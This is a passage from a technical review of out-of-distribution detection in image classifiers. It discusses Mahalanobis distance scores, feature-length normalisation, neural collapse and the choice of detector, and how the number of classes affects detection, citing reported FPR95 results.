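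A second calculation shows that the product can't determine detection by itself. Any network's features can be rescaled so that the variance within classes is 1 in every direction. This makes the slope zero, so $m|s|$ also becomes zero, its best possible value. But the Mahalanobis distance already divides by these variances, so every input gets the same score as before. The link between $m|s|$ and detection must therefore come from something else that tends to change with $m|s|$ when real networks are trained, such as the amount of pretraining data.

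The correlation is probably real, since 0.85 is high for a sample of 22 networks. Its strength is harder to judge, because the networks are far from independent (six are versions of EVA02 and five are versions of the standard ViT) and because Janiak and colleagues arrived at the product after examining many other measures on similar networks.

Detection can also improve as the ID distribution becomes looser. Barkley and colleagues fitted their label-free Gaussian to features from three sizes of DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2, with CIFAR-10 as ID data and CIFAR-100 as OOD data. In the larger networks the ID distances spread out more, but detection improved because the OOD images moved outward even more. This result concerns the spread of the data as a whole rather than of each class. With the largest DINOv3, a small diffusion model trained on unlabelled features detected CIFAR-10 images among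 CIFAR-100 images with an AUROC of 0.943, close to what Fort and colleagues had achieved by fine-tuning on the labels.

### A large average gap can still leave a high FPR95

Janiak and colleagues also computed how much more each principal direction contributes to the distance of an average OOD input than to that of an average ID input. A version of BEiTv2 fine-tuned on the 1,000 ID classes showed a larger difference along many directions than one fine-tuned on ImageNet-21k. Yet the version fine-tuned on the ID classes detected NINCO images slightly worse with the class distance (an FPR95 of 50.6% against 47.5%) and much worse with the relative distance (45.6% against 33.9%).

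This is possible because FPR95 depends on the tails of the two distributions. Suppose all distances are normally distributed, and ID distances average 100 with a standard deviation of 10. The threshold that accepts 95% of ID inputs is then about 116. If OOD distances average 140 with a standard deviation of 40, the detector accepts 28% of OOD inputs. If they average 130 with a standard deviation of 5, it accepts 0.3%. The ID-OOD separability that Ming and colleagues measure in degrees is also a difference between averages, so the same caution applies to it.

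The useful directions also differed between networks. Some reached nearly their best FPR95 with a few high-variance directions, while others needed most of them. The ViT trained only on ImageNet-21k did best with the low-variance directions, as Kamoi and Kobayashi's much smaller networks had on house numbers.

### Feature length

Müller and Hein found a more concrete reason why the Mahalanobis distance works on one network and fails on another. They first compared two classifiers on NINCO. The distance had an FPR95 of 31.3% with a ViT that was 84.5% accurate on ImageNet, but 58.2% with a SwinV2 transformer that was 87.1% accurate.

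The difference came from the lengths of the feature vectors. If each class followed a Gaussian in about a thousand dimensions, nearly all of its vectors would have almost the same length, because independent deviations in so many directions average out. The ViT's features roughly fit this pattern. SwinV2's vary a great deal in length, both within and between classes, so one shared covariance matrix fits its classes badly. As a result, short vectors got small distances and long vectors got large ones, whether the input was ID or OOD. Many OOD images produced short vectors, so the detector accepted them.

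Müller and Hein supported this by directly changing the lengths of OOD images' feature vectors. Detection improved when they lengthened the vectors and got worse when they shortened them. Such an intervention is much better evidence of a cause than a correlation across networks.

Their remedy, Mahalanobis++, divides every feature vector by its length before estimating the means and covariance, and does the same with each new input. With SwinV2, this made the classes' variances more alike and lowered FPR95 on NINCO from 58.2% to 31.3%. Müller and Hein then tested 44 ImageNet networks on the five OOD datasets that Janiak and colleagues later used. The table gives average FPR95 before and after normalisation.

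| Network | Class distance | Relative distance |
|---|---|---|
| SwinV2-B | 41.6% → 26.7% | 36.9% → 30.6% |
| ConvNeXtV2-L | 27.8% → 18.8% | 25.8% → 23.0% |
| ViT-B with well-behaved lengths | 25.7% → 28.3% | 30.8% → 31.5% |
| ResNet-50 | 49.5% → 52.0% | 62.5% → 70.4% |
| ResNet-50, supervised contrastive | 95.5% → 44.5% | 90.2% → 63.7% |
| Average of 44 networks | 42.5% → 34.9% | 41.8% → 38.9% |

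Normalising improved the class distance on all but three networks. Two of these were exceptions that the explanation predicts, because they were ViTs whose feature lengths were already nearly constant. The third was the ordinary ResNet-50.

Normalising also made it possible to detect the synthetic images, such as plain black ones, that Mahalanobis detectors had missed in *In or Out?*. With SwinV2, the class distance failed 10 of the 17 tests before normalisation and none afterwards. With a transformer pretrained on captioned images, failures fell from 14 to none. On CIFAR-100, normalising reduced the average FPR95 over eight networks from 52.5% to 44.1%.

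The two ResNet-50 rows are the most relevant to clustering. Supervised contrastive training pulls features of the same class together. With raw features, the class distance failed on the contrastive network, accepting 95.5% of OOD images against 49.5% for the ordinary ResNet-50. Once the features were normalised, the contrastive network did better, accepting 44.5% against 52.0%. The nearest-neighbour method, which always normalises features, also did much better on the contrastive network (47.0% against 67.8%). Results from the raw distance alone would suggest that training for class clusters ruins detection. The order probably reverses because the contrastive loss compares the directions of features and leaves their lengths free to vary. The comparison uses one network of each kind, and their training recipes differ, so it doesn't show how much the clustering itself contributed.

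### An adjustable normalisation

Dividing by the full length discards it entirely, and on some networks length may carry useful information. Janiak and colleagues therefore divide by a power of the length:

$$\phi_\beta(z) = \frac{z}{\lVert z\rVert^{\beta}}.$$

With $\beta = 0$ the features are unchanged, and with $\beta = 1$ they all have length one, as in Mahalanobis++. With $\beta = 0.5$, vectors of length 4 and 9 become vectors of length 2 and 3, so the difference in length shrinks. Negative values of $\beta$ increase it.

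The best $\beta$ varied widely with both the network and the OOD data, and the OOD data are not available in advance. To choose $\beta$ from ID data alone, Janiak and colleagues compute $m|s|$ for a range of values and pick the most pronounced peak or trough inside that range. Most networks had a peak, so the rule selects the $\beta$ with the largest $m|s|$, even though a small $m|s|$ tends to accompany good detection across networks. In the other networks, the rule selects a trough. The relation between $m|s|$ and detection therefore changes direction from one network to the next, so the correlation across networks can't be used to decide how to adjust a particular one.

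Their explanation for the rule concerns how much the distances of ID inputs vary. They write the squared distance as the squared length of the displacement from the class mean times a "stretch" factor,

$$W = \sum_i \frac{p_i}{\lambda_i},$$

where $p_i$ is the share of the squared displacement along direction $i$. Displacements along low-variance directions count for more, so an uneven spectrum can make the scores of ordinary inputs erratic, which forces a looser threshold. But the two factors partly offset each other, because large displacements tend to lie along high-variance directions. If the features were exactly Gaussian, they would offset each other so well that the distances from the class mean would have the same distribution for every spectrum. The argument therefore needs features that are not Gaussian, which Müller and Hein's results suggest is common.

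Janiak and colleagues tested whether local dimension, slope and the curvature of the spectrum could predict this variability as $\beta$ changes. The median rank correlation was only 0.54, even when they fitted coefficients to each network separately.

The practical gain over Mahalanobis++ is small, so most users could simply normalise the features. Over 21 networks, the class distance had an average FPR95 of 40.4% with raw features, 37.6% with $\beta = 1$ and 37.2% with the chosen $\beta$. By the published figures, the chosen value beat both fixed settings on ten networks, equalled the better one on four, and did worse than at least one on seven. On the larger EVA02 it raised FPR95 from 37.0% to 40.2%. The improvement was greater on near-OOD data, with 57.8% against 59.0% for $\beta = 1$, but that comparison covered only twelve networks.

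### Collapse and the choice of detector

How training features cluster by class may affect which detector performs best more than how well the best detector performs. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025) examined this in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* by comparing 22 detectors. They trained VGG-13 networks from scratch and fine-tuned vision transformers on four datasets: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet, and CIFAR-100 with its classes merged into 20 larger ones. For VGG-13 they used three training methods, one with ordinary cross-entropy and two that also train the network to signal uncertainty or abstain. They grouped the OOD datasets into near, mid and far by their distance from the training data in the feature space of CLIP, a model trained on captioned images.

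With all three training methods, energy and the largest logit generally worked best for VGG-13 on near-OOD data. On more remote OOD data, scores that compare features with the class means or the decision boundaries generally did best. For the vision transformers, by contrast, the best detectors on mid and far data mostly measured how badly an input fits the main directions of the training features.

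The two kinds of network also differed greatly in neural collapse. The classifier's weights nearly lined up with the class means in VGG-13 but not in the transformers. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier computed eight measures of collapse for each network and found that networks with similar values also tended to rank the detectors similarly, with correlations between 0.37 and 0.70. Scores based on class means did better in more collapsed networks, as expected, since a class mean describes its class well only if the class's features cluster tightly. The association remained when Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier controlled for classification performance, but they note that it may not be causal and suggest training networks with controlled degrees of collapse.

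They then used the eight measures to predict a shortlist of good detectors for ResNet-18 networks after learning from VGG-13 alone. The best detector on the shortlist came much closer to the best of all 22 than any fixed choice did, cutting the shortfall by 55% on near-OOD data and 80% on far-OOD data. These figures somewhat overstate the method's benefit, because the shortlists had about eight members and a user without OOD data wouldn't know which to pick. Random shortlists of the same size cut the shortfall by 30% and 44%. On 47 ImageNet networks, the predicted shortlists did about as well as random ones, so the measures of collapse seem to help choose a detector only when the networks are closely related.

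### The number of classes

The networks compared often differ in how many classes they learned, which may affect detection independently of how tight each class is. In *MOS*, Huang and Li (2021) trained a large ResNet on random subsets of ImageNet, with 700 images per class, and detected OOD images by the maximum softmax probability. FPR95 rose from 17.3% with 50 classes to 76.9% with all 1,000.

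Part of this rise comes from lower confidence on the ID photographs. With 50 random classes, few are alike, so the network can be confident about most photographs, but with 1,000 it may divide the probability for a photograph of a terrier among several breeds. Suppose the threshold that accepts 95% of ID photographs is 0.7 with 50 classes and 0.3 with 1,000. An OOD image that scores 0.6 in both cases is then rejected with 50 classes and accepted with 1,000.

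Other scores also improve detection without making any cluster tighter. On a network with all 1,000 classes, Huang and Li lowered FPR95 from 77.0% to 54.3% with KL matching, which compares an input's class probabilities with the typical probabilities for each class. Their own method, MOS, lowered it to 40.0%, catching nearly half of the OOD images that the baseline had accepted. MOS sorts the classes into eight groups, such as animals, plants and artifacts, adds an "others" option to each group, and flags an input that gets a high probability of "others" in every group. Huang and Li trained only the last layer for MOS and kept the rest of the network frozen, so the features and their clusters did not change.

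*Provable Guarantees for Understanding Out-of-distribution Detection* offers a simple model in which more classes do hurt, and in which tightness decides by how much. *Provable Guarantees for Understanding Out-of-distribution Detection* (2021) places $k$ round Gaussian classes with variance 1 at equal distances from one another, and an OOD class at distance $\alpha$ from all of them. An input's score adds up its closeness to every class mean, $\exp(-\tfrac12\lVert x-\mu_i\rVert^2)$. Working out the averages, the gap between ID and OOD scores is proportional to

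$$1 + (k-1)\,e^{-\alpha^2/2} - k\,e^{-\alpha^2/4}.$$

Each extra class lowers the gap, because an OOD input is closer than an ID input to the classes the ID input does not belong to. With $\alpha = 4$, the gap is 0.82 for ten classes and 0.10 for fifty. With $\alpha = 6$, equivalent to the same layout with tighter classes, it is still 0.88 for a thousand. In this calculation, the OOD class does not shrink or move towards a training class, and the gap is again a difference between averages. The model therefore illustrates how clustering could offset the effect of many classes, but does not show that this happens in real networks.

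*The Challenge of Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Motor Imagery BCIs* (2026) compared networks trained on brain recordings of two and of three kinds of imagined movement, and found that the number of classes had no consistent effect on detection. In one dataset, the energy score worked significantly better with two classes. In another, the energy score and two other methods worked better with three. In the last, no method showed a significant difference.

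The effect of additional classes also depends on whether they come from new kinds of object or from finer labels on the same images. Huang and Li added new kinds of object along with their images, whereas in Long and colleagues' experiment with dogs, giving each breed its own label made unfamiliar breeds detectable. Finer labels can teach a network the features that reveal a new class, while adding kinds of object means there are more known classes for a new one to resemble. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier's two versions of CIFAR-100 have the same photographs with 20 and with 100 labels, so measuring cluster tightness and the detection of new classes on both would separate the effect of the number of labels from that of the variety of images.
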